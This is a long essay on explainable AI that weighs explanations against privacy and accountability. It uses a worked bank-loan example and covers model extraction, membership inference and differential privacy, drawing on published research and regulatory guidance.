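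The entry on privacy also combines a goal with a constraint. If nobody understands what a model has learned, it may store private information without anyone noticing, and an explanation could help to detect this. But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that explaining the model to unauthorized outsiders may compromise the privacy of the data behind it. Only detecting stored information is a goal in the same sense as the other eight, because the risk from outsiders is a reason to limit explanations. Most of the survey's later discussion of privacy is about risks of this kind.

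Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not include accountability among the nine goals and discuss it only later, when they turn from XAI to responsible AI.

### One principle among several

They define responsible AI as a set of principles that organizations should follow when using AI. They observe that such sets usually include a separate principle for explainability, and insist that "XAI does not suffice on its own" for using AI responsibly. Their main example comes from Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company where two of them worked. Four of its principles call for AI that is fair, transparent and explainable, centred on people, and built with privacy and security in mind. A fifth extends these to suppliers and partners.

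Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that privacy and security matter for all software, so a company can rely on procedures it already has. This is a good reason to treat privacy as a separate principle. The bank had to protect its customers' records long before it used a neural network, and would still have to if it went back to the formula.

For accountability, they use a European list with four parts: making systems open to audit, reducing and reporting harm, documenting trade-offs, and providing redress when something goes wrong. They connect XAI to the first two, because explanations can help auditors and regulators understand a system and can help reveal discrimination, which makes harm easier to report and reduce. They suggest no role for XAI in documenting trade-offs or providing redress. An auditor might use SHAP to discover that the bank's network relies on postcodes, but the bank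 would still need a complaints procedure and a way to correct its decisions.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss privacy mainly in terms of data fusion, which means combining information from several sources. Suppose the bank adds a phone company's records to its own. If an explanation shows that late phone bills lowered an applicant's score, the loan officer learns something the applicant may never have told the bank. They raise several such possibilities, including that an explanation of one model might help someone infer the inputs of another. They reported no experiments on the question, and wrote that nobody had yet analysed data fusion, privacy and explainability together.

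They treat model confidentiality as a further problem. A company that spent years developing a model may lose the value of that work if explanations help a competitor copy it. Model confidentiality protects the bank, whereas data privacy protects its customers. A method that hides the formula from competitors might not protect the people whose records were used to train the model.

The survey concludes that interpretability "must be addressed jointly" with data privacy, model confidentiality, fairness and accountability. This is consistent with the statement that XAI is only one principle among several. If explainability already included privacy, researchers who studied explainability would already be studying privacy. The two need to be studied jointly because they are separate and can conflict.

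Elsewhere in the conclusion, however, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe XAI as "a core concept to ensure" the other principles. Their own analysis does not support this, because it connects XAI to only half of the items they list under accountability and gives more reasons for caution about privacy than examples of XAI protecting it.

### Accountability as a dimension of XAI

Some authors place accountability inside XAI. Hussain, Hussain and Hossain (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): An Engineering Perspective*, call it an important "legal dimension" of XAI and connect it to the GDPR and to liability. They give the example of a patient wearing sensors that send data to a phone or a cloud service for processing. Doctors and insurers may receive the results. Hussain and colleagues argue that anyone assessing the risks of sharing these results should also consider who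 would be liable for a mishap.

However, the example is about sharing data and has little to do with explaining a model. If the cloud service leaked the patient's results, she could have a claim against it whether or not she understood how it calculated them. Hussain and colleagues also define XAI as a set of techniques for turning black-box algorithms into ones whose results and steps people can follow, and rules on liability don't fit that definition.

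Hussain and colleagues also list questions that different groups might ask about a system. Engineers might ask how a prediction changes with a particular variable, and XAI methods can help answer this. Users might ask how the system protects their data and whether they can challenge its decisions. The answers to the users' questions depend on the company's security measures, its complaints procedure and the law, and an attribution or counterfactual would not supply them. So there are good reasons to discuss accountability with the people who receive explanations, but Hussain and colleagues do not show that accountability is a dimension of XAI.

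### XAI as the foundation of responsible AI

In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) make the broader claim that responsible AI could not exist without explainability. They examined 18 sets of principles: four from academic papers, eight from governments and public bodies, and six from companies. From these they derived six "pillars" of responsible AI: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. All 18 sets included privacy, and all except Samsung's included accountability. Many earlier authors had counted explainability as another pillar, but Baker and Xiang treat it as the foundation of all six.

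Their evidence consists mostly of cases in which XAI was useful. One of the accountability cases is a procedure for checking credit-scoring models. Analysts first shuffle the values of one input among the applicants and measure how much worse the model performs, which shows how important that input is overall. They then plot how the score changes with the most important inputs, and finally use LIME and SHAP to explain individual decisions. The procedure's developers think it meets the main regulatory requirements.

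Another case concerns a self-driving car that changes lanes to avoid one car and hits a second. Investigators could use XAI tools to find out why the car changed lanes, and a court could use their findings to decide what caused the accident and who was liable.

In both cases an explanation gives useful information to a regulator or court, but only the regulator or court can hold someone accountable. Baker and Xiang's definition obscures this difference by saying that accountability "ensures that a model can justify its decisions". Under that definition, a model that produces explanations already seems to satisfy much of the principle. But if accountability means that people have to answer to someone who can impose consequences, an explanation is only one of the things it may require.

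The frameworks that Baker and Xiang reviewed disagree on whether people or the AI itself should be accountable. Microsoft states that people should be accountable for AI systems, whereas Google wants AI to "be accountable to people". Baker and Xiang place the European guidelines among those that hold the AI itself accountable. But the version that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues summarize requires whoever decides on a trade-off to answer for it, and calls for protecting whistle-blowers. These provisions only make sense for people and organizations. Baker and Xiang also cite another survey for the view that transparency can support accountability but does not guarantee it.

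Baker and Xiang's case for privacy is weaker, and they concede that XAI supports it only "in an indirect manner". Techniques that protect personal data can make a model harder to understand. They argue that if XAI methods still work on such a model, developers can protect the data without giving up transparency.

One of their examples is a model that detects irregular heartbeats. Its developers used federated learning, in which each institution trains a model on its own patients and shares the model but not the patients' records. The developers could still produce heatmaps showing which parts of a heart signal had influenced the result. In another study, researchers added random noise to data to conceal individuals and found that the SHAP values changed little, though more for simple linear models than for more advanced ones.

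These results suggest that developers can often combine explanations with data protection. But in the heartbeat example, federated learning protected the patients, and it would have protected them just as well without the heatmap. The studies show that explanations can be produced within privacy constraints, not that privacy depends on XAI. Baker and Xiang also cite attacks that succeeded slightly more often against models with explanations, which would be odd if privacy depended on explanation.

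Examples of XAI helping cannot prove that responsible AI is impossible without it. Baker and Xiang would also have to show that no other method would work. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-classification programs is a counterexample for fairness, because it exposed bias without explaining any model.

### How official documents divide the subject

In April 2019 an independent expert group that the European Commission had set up published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines contain seven requirements. One is privacy and data governance, another is accountability, and explainability belongs to a third, transparency. (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count only six, because they run transparency together with fairness.)

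The four-part list for accountability comes from these guidelines. Its part on trade-offs gives accountability a role that surveys of XAI rarely discuss. If two requirements conflict, an organization has to document how it balanced them, keep the balance under review and answer for it. If it cannot find an ethically acceptable balance, it should not use the system in that form. So if the bank considers showing applicants the files of similar customers, someone has to weigh explanation against privacy, decide how much to reveal and take responsibility for the decision.

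The guidelines are not binding. The EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats their seven requirements in a recital, which also describes them as non-binding.

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reviewed many such documents and counted how often each principle appeared. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues used an early version of the review, in which 28 of 32 documents covered explainability, as evidence that their subject was important worldwide. The final version, which Jessica Fjeld and colleagues published in January 2020, covers 36 documents. Privacy and accountability each appear in 97 percent of them, and transparency and explainability, treated as one theme, in 94 percent. The 94 percent may not be comparable with the earlier 28 of 32, because the theme includes transparency.

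The review covers only that period and is not a binding standard. It shows that organizations that adopt one of these principles usually adopt the others, but it does not show that they regard privacy or accountability as part of explainability. The review treats them as separate themes.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, draws the line most clearly. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, its report on the subject, set out these requirements for an explainable system:

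- It gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- The people who are meant to receive the explanation can understand it.
- The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output.
- The system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in the output.

Under the fourth principle, a network the bank trained on personal loans should give no score for a company. None of the four principles concerns privacy or accountability. Phillips and colleagues list both among the other characteristics of a trustworthy system, but say their report covers only explainability.

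They do recognize a constraint, since several explanations of the same system could together expose a company's intellectual property even if no single one would. They also accept that some AI systems may not need explanations, which is hard to reconcile with Baker and Xiang's view that responsible AI cannot exist without XAI.

But their idea of an explanation is broader than the four principles suggest. It can cover a system's "process", which includes its documentation and information about the data its developers used. If the bank told an applicant which past loans it had trained the network on, this could count as an explanation, although she would still not know why the network had refused her.

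NIST invited comments on a draft of the report in 2020 and issued the final text in September 2021. The report is meant to guide research and measurement, and has no legal force. In January 2023 NIST published a broader, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. "Explainable and interpretable" is one and "privacy-enhanced" is another, while accountability is listed together with transparency. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for changes to the framework concerning misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not these characteristics.

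### Explanations of data and responsibility

British guidance divides the subject differently. In 2017 an independent review for the government recommended that two bodies develop a framework for explaining AI decisions: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. According to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, the aim was "to improve transparency and accountability". The two bodies published their guidance in May 2020, according to Hackston's (2021) ICO blog post, *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'*.

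Accountability was thus a purpose of the guidance from the start, but the ICO and the Turing Institute also made it part of what an explanation contains. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types, which the bank might use as follows:

| Type of explanation | What it covers | What the bank might tell the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Her income was below average and she had missed a payment |
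| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review | The lending team manages the model, and a review takes two weeks |
| Data | What data the organization used, and how | The missed payment came from a credit agency's records |
| Fairness | Steps to avoid bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | The bank compares its refusal rates for men and women |
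| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable and secure | The bank checks the model's predictions against later repayments |
| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | The bank monitors how refusals affect applicants |

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods mainly help with the rationale. The bank could not use them to find out who approved the network or which agency supplied a record. It would need documents and people who knew the answers.

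For each type, the ICO distinguishes explanations of the outcome in a particular case from explanations of the process, which show that an organization designed and used its system responsibly. Strictly speaking, it considers the responsibility explanation to be entirely about process, but it still wants organizations to tell people how to request a human review, how long this will take and what the reviewer will consider. An applicant who disputes the missed payment could use the data explanation to trace the record and the responsibility explanation to find someone who can correct the decision.

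The ICO and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from the same dictionary definition of an explanation, but only the ICO keeps the word "someone". An organization can explain who checked a model and where its data came from, but an explanation limited to what the model produces to make its own functioning clear would leave these facts out. Whether accountability and data belong in an explanation therefore depends partly on whether it is meant to explain the model or the organization's decision to rely on it. Most XAI methods explain the model, but a person who wants to contest a refusal may also need to know about the decision to rely on it.

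Even under the broader definition, an explanation covers only part of privacy and accountability. Telling an applicant that the bank used her payment history does not keep that history confidential. The ICO claims only that the responsibility explanation "makes accountability traceable". An applicant may know which team to contact and still be ignored.

The ICO presents the guidance as good practice, and it has never been a statutory code. By December 2025, the guidance's main page, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, carried a notice that the guidance was under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO's *Artificial intelligence* page still listed it in June 2026.

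The ICO is preparing a code with a firmer legal basis. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) reports that regulations taking effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Separately, the ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions between 31 March and 29 May. The code was still in preparation in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) and Figueiredo's *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox* (2026). Until the ICO publishes the code, organizations cannot know whether it will keep the six types of explanation.

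## Can a model be explained without exposing its data?

The owner of a model can sometimes explain it without exposing anyone's data, but a faithful explanation always reveals something about the model, because it rules out every model that would have produced a different explanation. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) point out in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that random noise would be perfectly safe to release but useless. The harm depends on what an explanation reveals and who can see it. Researchers have studied this mostly by carrying out attacks on models.

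### What can leak, and about whom

Even a decision without an explanation releases information. Suppose an outsider knows that the bank uses a linear formula and that, among applicants with no missed payments, it approved one with an income of 30 and refused one with 20. She can conclude that it would also refuse one with an income of 10. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) derive all the further decisions that follow from a given set of decisions by a linear model in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. Explanations narrow down the possible formulas much faster than decisions alone.

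Explanations can expose the bank's confidential model, the past borrowers' records that trained it, and the private data of the applicants it scores. Suppose an attribution shows that the refused applicant's income lowered her score by 0.4 compared with the average applicant, who earns 40. Anyone who knows that the formula multiplies income by 0.04 can work out that she earns 10 less than average, or 30. This does no harm if only she receives the explanation, but *DeepLeak* (2026) describes attacks that recovered private inputs from SHAP-style attributions on commercial machine-learning platforms.

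Allana and colleagues reviewed the research on such leaks, and on defences against them, published between 2019 and 2024. Their search returned 1,943 different publications, of which they kept 57. They found four types of attack in the wider literature on machine learning, three of which researchers had carried out with explanations:

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Explanations that researchers have exploited |
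|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a person's record was in the training data | Attributions, counterfactuals, influential training records, decision trees |
| Model inversion | A person's data, in full or in part | Attributions, counterfactuals taken from real records, influential training records, decision trees and rule lists |
| Model extraction | How to build a working copy of the model | Attributions and counterfactuals |
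| Property inference | A fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women | None reported |

Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on people with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Model extraction mainly harms the model's owner, but an attacker who has a copy can also use it to look for personal data.

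### Recovering the loan formula

The simplest kind of attribution is a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input. For the bank's formula, the gradient is (0.04, −0.5) for every applicant. An outsider who sees it and knows that an applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment scored −0.3 can work out the whole model. Income adds 1.2 to that score and the missed payment subtracts 0.5, so the constant must be −1.0.

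Counterfactuals reveal almost as much. The refused applicant learns that the bank would have approved her with an income of 37.5. Another applicant, with an income of 20 and no missed payments, learns that he would have needed 25. If they compare letters, they have two points on the decision boundary, (37.5, 1) and (25, 0). Assuming the formula is linear, each missed payment raises the required income by 12.5, so someone with two missed payments needs 50. The applicants can work out all of the bank's decisions this way, but not its scores, because doubling every number in the formula would change the scores without moving the boundary. If they also knew one applicant's score, they could calculate everyone else's.

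None of this exposes the past borrowers. The bank fitted three numbers to thousands of loans, so knowing those numbers reveals almost nothing about any single loan. A model's owner can therefore lose all secrecy over the model with practically no loss of privacy for the people in the training data.

With more inputs, the number of counterfactuals an attacker needs depends on how the bank measures the "smallest" change. Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough to find the boundary of a linear model if the bank uses ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the change gives the relative weights of the inputs. If the bank treats 12.5 thousand of income as equivalent to one missed payment, and allows fractions of a payment, the nearest counterfactual would be an income of 33.75 thousand and 0.7 missed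 payments. Both inputs have moved by 0.3 units, so they must have equal weight in those units.

If the bank instead adds up the changes to each input, it can always find a nearest counterfactual that changes only one, such as income, which reveals less about the others. The researchers' method then normally needs *p* + 1 counterfactuals for a model with *p* inputs, or 51 for a linear model with fifty inputs. A bank might also add a safety margin and tell the applicant to aim for an income of 40, so that a small drop in her pay would not lead to another refusal. With such a margin, the attacker also needs an ordinary decision for each counterfactual, which doubles the number of queries.

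These results are for linear models whose inputs can take any value, unlike a count of missed payments. They also assume that the bank always finds the exact nearest counterfactual and that the attacker knows the size of any safety margin. But linear models are common in banking, partly because regulators want lenders to document and explain their models.

### Copying more complex models

A neural network takes more queries because its gradient is not the same everywhere. Suppose the bank's score rises by 0.04 for each thousand of income up to 60, and by 0.01 after that. The attacker finds a gradient of 0.04 at an income of 40 and 0.01 at 100, so she knows there is a bend between them. She then queries the midpoint, 70, finds a gradient of 0.01, and concludes that the bend is between 40 and 70. She can keep halving the interval until she has located the bend as precisely as she likes. She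 can work out how sharp the bend is from the difference between the two gradients, −0.03.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, turned this idea into a method for networks of the form

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + wₕ max(Aₕ·x, 0)

Each of the *h* hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit adds one bend to the model's output, and the change in gradient across that bend equals the unit's weights, though the sign may be flipped. The method finds the bends one at a time by repeated halving, then solves a set of equations for the signs.

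With high probability, it recovers a network that gives identical outputs after a number of queries proportional to *h* log *h*. The number of inputs does not affect how many queries are needed, because each gradient contains one number per input. An attacker who sees only predictions needs a number of queries at least proportional to *h* times the number of inputs.

The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more hidden units than inputs. The bank's network has fifty inputs and a hundred thousand weights. With a single hidden layer, it would have nearly 2,000 units, so the theorem would not cover it. The network could still be vulnerable, because an attacker may not need an exact copy.

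Milli and colleagues tested approximate copying on image classifiers by training a new network to match the original's predictions and gradients. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95 percent accuracy, or 1,000 queries with predictions alone. On a harder set of colour photographs, copying a similar network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients also helped when the attacker had no suitable images and submitted random noise. With noise as input, the copy of the digit network reached 84 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries and 71 percent after 10,000 prediction queries.

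A lender is more likely to send its customers counterfactuals than gradients. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) studied an attacker who submits data to a model, collects its predictions and counterfactuals, and trains a copy on them. Every counterfactual is an extra example with the opposite decision, usually close to the decision boundary, where examples are most informative. According to Allana and colleagues, the copies closely matched the original models after relatively few queries. The copies improved further when the system gave several different counterfactuals per query.

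This kind of copy can have its boundary in the wrong place. If the training examples are a refusal at an income of 30 and an approval at 37.5, the copy may put the boundary halfway between them, at 33.75. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by also asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which here would be a refusal just below 37.5. For decision trees, Otto and colleagues cite work by Khouna and colleagues (2025) that uses counterfactuals to reconstruct the tree exactly, with a guarantee on the number of queries.

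When Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, one attraction was that a company would reveal little about its model. That holds for a single letter explaining a complex model's decision, but not for a website that lets anyone test thousands of invented applicants.

### Was this person in the training data?

A model can reveal who was in its training data if it behaves differently for those people. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples, so the model's predictions for them tend to be more certain. When a prediction is certain, small changes to the person's details barely affect the output, so the numbers in a gradient-based explanation are small. Shokri and colleagues used this to build an attack that measures the variance of the numbers in each explanation and guesses that a record was in the training data if the variance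 is below a threshold.

They tested the attack on neural networks trained on six sets of data, with 100 attacks on each. Half the records the attacker examined had been used for training, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Gradients did better than guessing on only two of the six:

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
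|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs in 10 categories | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No |

A large gap between the two accuracies suggests overfitting, meaning the model has learned peculiarities of its training records that don't apply to other cases. The models for diabetic patients and census records hardly overfitted, so they revealed little about their training records. But overfitting alone wasn't enough for the attack to work. It failed on the photograph models, which overfitted badly, because their gradients varied so much from image to image.

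The number of inputs also mattered. The shopping data had 600 and the hospital-stay data had 6,170. In experiments with artificial data, gradients were almost unrelated to membership with fewer than about 100 inputs. The relationship appeared at around 1,000 to 10,000 inputs and then weakened. The bank's two-input formula is an extreme case because its gradient is the same for everyone, so it cannot distinguish past borrowers from anyone else.

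An attacker without inside information could set the threshold by training a few models on similar data and seeing which threshold worked for them. This did nearly as well as using the best possible threshold. But explanations added little for an attacker who already had the model's predicted probabilities and errors. When Shokri and colleagues combined all three, the attack did no better than with the most useful one alone. So an explanation reveals the most when the system would otherwise give only a yes or no.

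LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input, did not reveal membership in these tests. LIME was slow to compute, so the researchers tested it only on the shopping and hospital-stay data, with models trained on just 1,000 records. With so few records, the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data, so only the hospital-stay result suggests that LIME is safer than gradients.

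Shokri and colleagues suspect that these methods leak less because they query the model on altered inputs unlike any real record, where its behaviour reveals little about the training data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, gives the same reason. But if a model has memorized its training records, an explanation that hides this omits something important about the model. Later research also makes the safety of these methods less certain. Allana and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues devised a membership attack that works with LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad. It alters the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's confidence drops. The drop tends to be larger for training records.

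One test of privacy is not enough, because a method may hide the training records in one set of tests and do nothing to stop an attacker from copying the model in another. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad helped the attacker copy a model practically as much as ordinary gradients did.

Counterfactuals can reveal membership too. In 2023 Pawelczyk and colleagues studied recourse, or telling people what to change to get a better decision. According to Allana and colleagues, they proposed two attacks. One uses the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual. If training has pushed the decision boundary away from the borrowers in the training data, they will on average need larger changes than other people to flip the decision. The other attack works better because it adds a statistical test comparing how likely that distance would be for members and non-members. Overfitting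 and the number of inputs affect these attacks, as they do attacks that use gradients.

An inherently interpretable model can still expose its training data. Naretto and colleagues found that membership attacks succeeded more often against decision trees, and against TREPAN trees built to imitate a black box, than against the black boxes themselves. A large tree can contain a branch that fits only one past borrower, and anyone who reads the tree can see the details that set that borrower apart.

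### Explanations made of other people's records

The most serious leaks occur when the explanation is a training record. One method explains a decision by finding the training examples that most influenced it, meaning those whose removal would most change the model's error on that case. A bank that used this method would show applicants other people's files.

Shokri and colleagues found that when a model explained its prediction for a training record, the explanation often included that record, which proves that the person was in the data. They also tried to recover as many records as possible by requesting one explanation after another. Random queries soon stopped producing new records because a few unusual ones influenced most decisions, so the researchers designed queries to avoid the influence of records they had already found. For data with many inputs, they recovered nearly the whole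 training set. Members of minorities were especially at risk because unusual records have more influence.

Some counterfactual methods also return a real person's data, taken from the most similar past applicant who received the other decision. Suppose the refused applicant learns that the bank approved a 52-year-old from a certain village who earns 38 thousand. If she knows only one 52-year-old there, she has learned her neighbour's income. Goethals and colleagues proposed making these counterfactuals *k*-anonymous, so that each description fits at least *k* people. The bank might give an age range and a region instead of an exact age and a village. Berning and colleagues found that this worked only where the data contained many similar people, and that increasing *k* did not improve privacy proportionately. A calculated counterfactual, such as an income of 37.5 thousand, avoids the problem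 because it doesn't describe anyone in particular.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Most of these defences address a particular attack. Differential privacy instead limits what anyone can learn about a person's record from a result, whatever method or outside knowledge they use. It applies to procedures that include some randomness. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

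Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and smaller values give more protection. For ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so a result reveals very little about whether someone was in the data. For ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. Many practical systems use a weaker version that also allows a small probability, δ, of exceeding the limit.

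The bank could use this for the average income that its attributions take as a reference point. Suppose it caps incomes at 200 thousand and averages over 1,000 applicants. Changing one record can then move the average by at most 200/1,000 = 0.2 thousand. A standard method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 0.2/ε. For ε = 1, the average is typically off by 0.2 thousand, which shifts an income attribution by only 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008. But if the bank compares the applicant with a group of just 20 people, one record can move the average by 10 thousand, and the typical shift is 0.4, as large as the attribution of −0.4 that the bank is trying to report.

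This protects only the average. To protect everything the model has learned from past borrowers, the bank has to add noise during training. The usual method for neural networks limits how much each record can change the weights at every step, and then adds noise to the total. The model's privacy guarantee then covers any number of explanations that the bank calculates from the finished model alone. It does not cover explanations that use the records again, such as lists of influential borrowers.

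Another option is to train the model normally and add noise to each explanation, but each one uses up some of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, 100 explanations at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10. Allana and colleagues describe a method by Patel and colleagues that makes the budget last longer by reusing earlier explanations. A third option is to add noise to the training records themselves. Ezzeddine (2024), in *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems*, considers it an open question whether protecting the model or the explanations is more effective.

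### What the protection costs

Adding noise during training usually makes a model less accurate, and adding noise to an explanation makes the explanation less faithful to the model. The studies that Allana and colleagues reviewed found both effects. Some reduced membership inference, but the level of protection they used also reduced accuracy. Explanation quality could fall more for minority groups, for the same reason that noise distorted the average of 20 people more than the average of 1,000. People with unusual records may therefore have to choose between weaker privacy and worse explanations.

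Explanations can also become unstable. If the bank adds fresh noise each time, an applicant who asks twice may be told first that her income mattered most and then that her missed payment did. Two applicants with identical details could receive different reasons, which is hard to reconcile with the stability that Sovrano and colleagues think the AI Act requires. Reusing an earlier explanation avoids this for identical cases. So does adding the noise only during training, although the reasons may still change when the model is retrained.

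Protecting privacy does not always make a model much less accurate. Nori and colleagues applied differential privacy to explainable boosting machines, which learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results. These models remained accurate even with small privacy budgets. Because people can read the curves, they can also correct errors introduced by the noise. If noise made the bank's curve for income dip at 45 thousand, an analyst could see the dip and require that the score never fall as income rises.

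Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a training record, but it does not keep the bank's formula secret, and an accurate differentially private model may still be easy to copy. It also does not hide the details of the applicant who is asking for an explanation. If age and length of credit history are closely related, an attacker can still infer one from the other.

Allana and colleagues group the other defences into anonymization, encryption, noise added to sensitive outputs, federated learning and a few less common techniques. Differential privacy and anonymization are the most widely studied. Encryption and federated learning protect records while organizations compute with them or train a shared model, but they don't change what a finished explanation reveals. In Ezzeddine's experiments with a network divided between several parties, an attacker on the central server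 could exploit gradient-based explanations without access to the original inputs. Adding noise to explanations has shown promise against attempts to reconstruct images from them, but it has not stopped some methods of copying a model.

### When explanations protect privacy

Explanations can also help an organization find privacy problems, such as an unjustified use of postcodes. They can reveal the influence of data the organization has removed. If a bank drops age from a network's inputs, an attribution could show that the network relies heavily on length of credit history, which is closely related to age.

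The methods behind the worst leaks are useful for this kind of check. If a past borrower's record has an unusually large influence on the model's prediction for that borrower, the model may have memorized it. The bank could remove the record, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes. It could also run a membership inference attack on its own model and measure how often the attack is right, since it knows who was in the training data. The ICO named membership inference as a threat in its 2020 draft guidance on auditing AI.

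These checks can miss problems. An attribution may divide the influence of age among several related inputs, so none looks important. Whatever made LIME appear safe in Shokri and colleagues' tests might also keep it from showing an auditor that a model has memorized its data. A failed attack shows only that one method did not work, whereas differential privacy gives a guarantee against all attacks.

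But the bank can do all this without releasing any explanations. Its auditors can examine influential records that no applicant should see, as long as the bank controls access. An organization can therefore get much of the privacy benefit from explanations it keeps internal, and avoid most of the risk, which comes from releasing them.

### When the conflict is severe and when it is slight

The conflict is severe when an explanation contains real training records, since no one can show an applicant another person's file and also keep it private. It can also be severe for overfitted models with hundreds or thousands of inputs, especially if outsiders can request unlimited gradients. A hospital would face this conflict if it trained a network on a few thousand detailed patient records and put it online with an explanation tool. It would do better to offer calculated counterfactuals, limit the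 number of queries and train the model with differential privacy, even if this made the model somewhat less accurate.

Data privacy gives the bank hardly any reason to withhold a counterfactual from the refused loan applicant. She already knows her own income and payment history, she needs only one explanation, and a model with few inputs and many training records reveals little about any past borrower. The bank may still want to keep its formula secret for commercial reasons, but the GDPR requires an authority or court to weigh that interest against her right to an explanation.

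Most cases fall between these two, and the evidence for them is thinner. Many of the experiments used standard research datasets and gave the attacker favourable conditions, such as knowing that exactly half the records were in the training data. Allana and colleagues also found no accepted measure of how much private information an explanation reveals, and little work on explanations for large language models, which can memorize parts of their training text. Until one exists, an organization can best estimate its risk by attacking its model with the same explanations and number of queries it plans to offer the public.

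## Does an explanation make anyone accountable?

The bank can usually send a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation with little risk to anyone's privacy, but the explanation alone does not make the bank accountable to her. Somebody must also be able to question the bank, judge its answers and impose consequences. An explanation can provide evidence for that process, but researchers have shown that this evidence can be false. For some purposes, such as finding discrimination, a simple comparison of approval rates works better than an explanation.

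### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In its place, Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), proposed a narrow definition. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, an audit office, a parliament or a single person. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his seven elements also fit the bank:

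| Element | In the bank's case | What an explanation of the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship with a forum | The applicant, a data protection authority or a court | Nothing |
| An obligation to answer | A law, or the bank's own promise | Nothing |
| Explanation and justification | Why the bank refused her, and why that was reasonable | The factors behind the refusal, but not why the bank may rely on them |
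| The actor's conduct | How the bank chose its model, data and cut-off score | Little, because it describes the model's behaviour |
| Questions | Whether the missed payment on her record is hers | Some idea of what to ask |
| Judgement | Whether the refusal was lawful | Evidence |
| Possible consequences | A new decision, compensation or a fine | Nothing |

If the bank sends its SHAP values from a no-reply address, it has informed the applicant without answering to her. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can often only expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. The applicant is a weak forum because she can ask questions and form a judgement but has little to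 threaten the bank with.

Lindberg objects that the terms "actor" and "forum" only rename components of older theories, and make it harder to distinguish accountability from other limits on power. This objection is about what to call the parts of accountability and where its boundaries lie. It does not imply that an explanation alone is enough to make someone accountable.

Bovens also argues that transparency is not the same as accountability, because an organization can publish information without any particular forum examining it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a similar argument about algorithms in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), pointing out that people may see exactly how a system harms them and still have no power to stop it. They recommended examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, not only the model. In the bank's case, that would include the managers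 who set the cut-off score and the agency that supplied the payment records.

The applicant also has to be able to use the explanation. In India, she may be reading it in her second language on a basic phone, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

### The case for explanation

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-developed case for explanation as a tool of accountability. A working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists examined when American law requires people to explain decisions. They found that these situations varied widely but that the required content was fairly consistent. People usually have to explain which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently.

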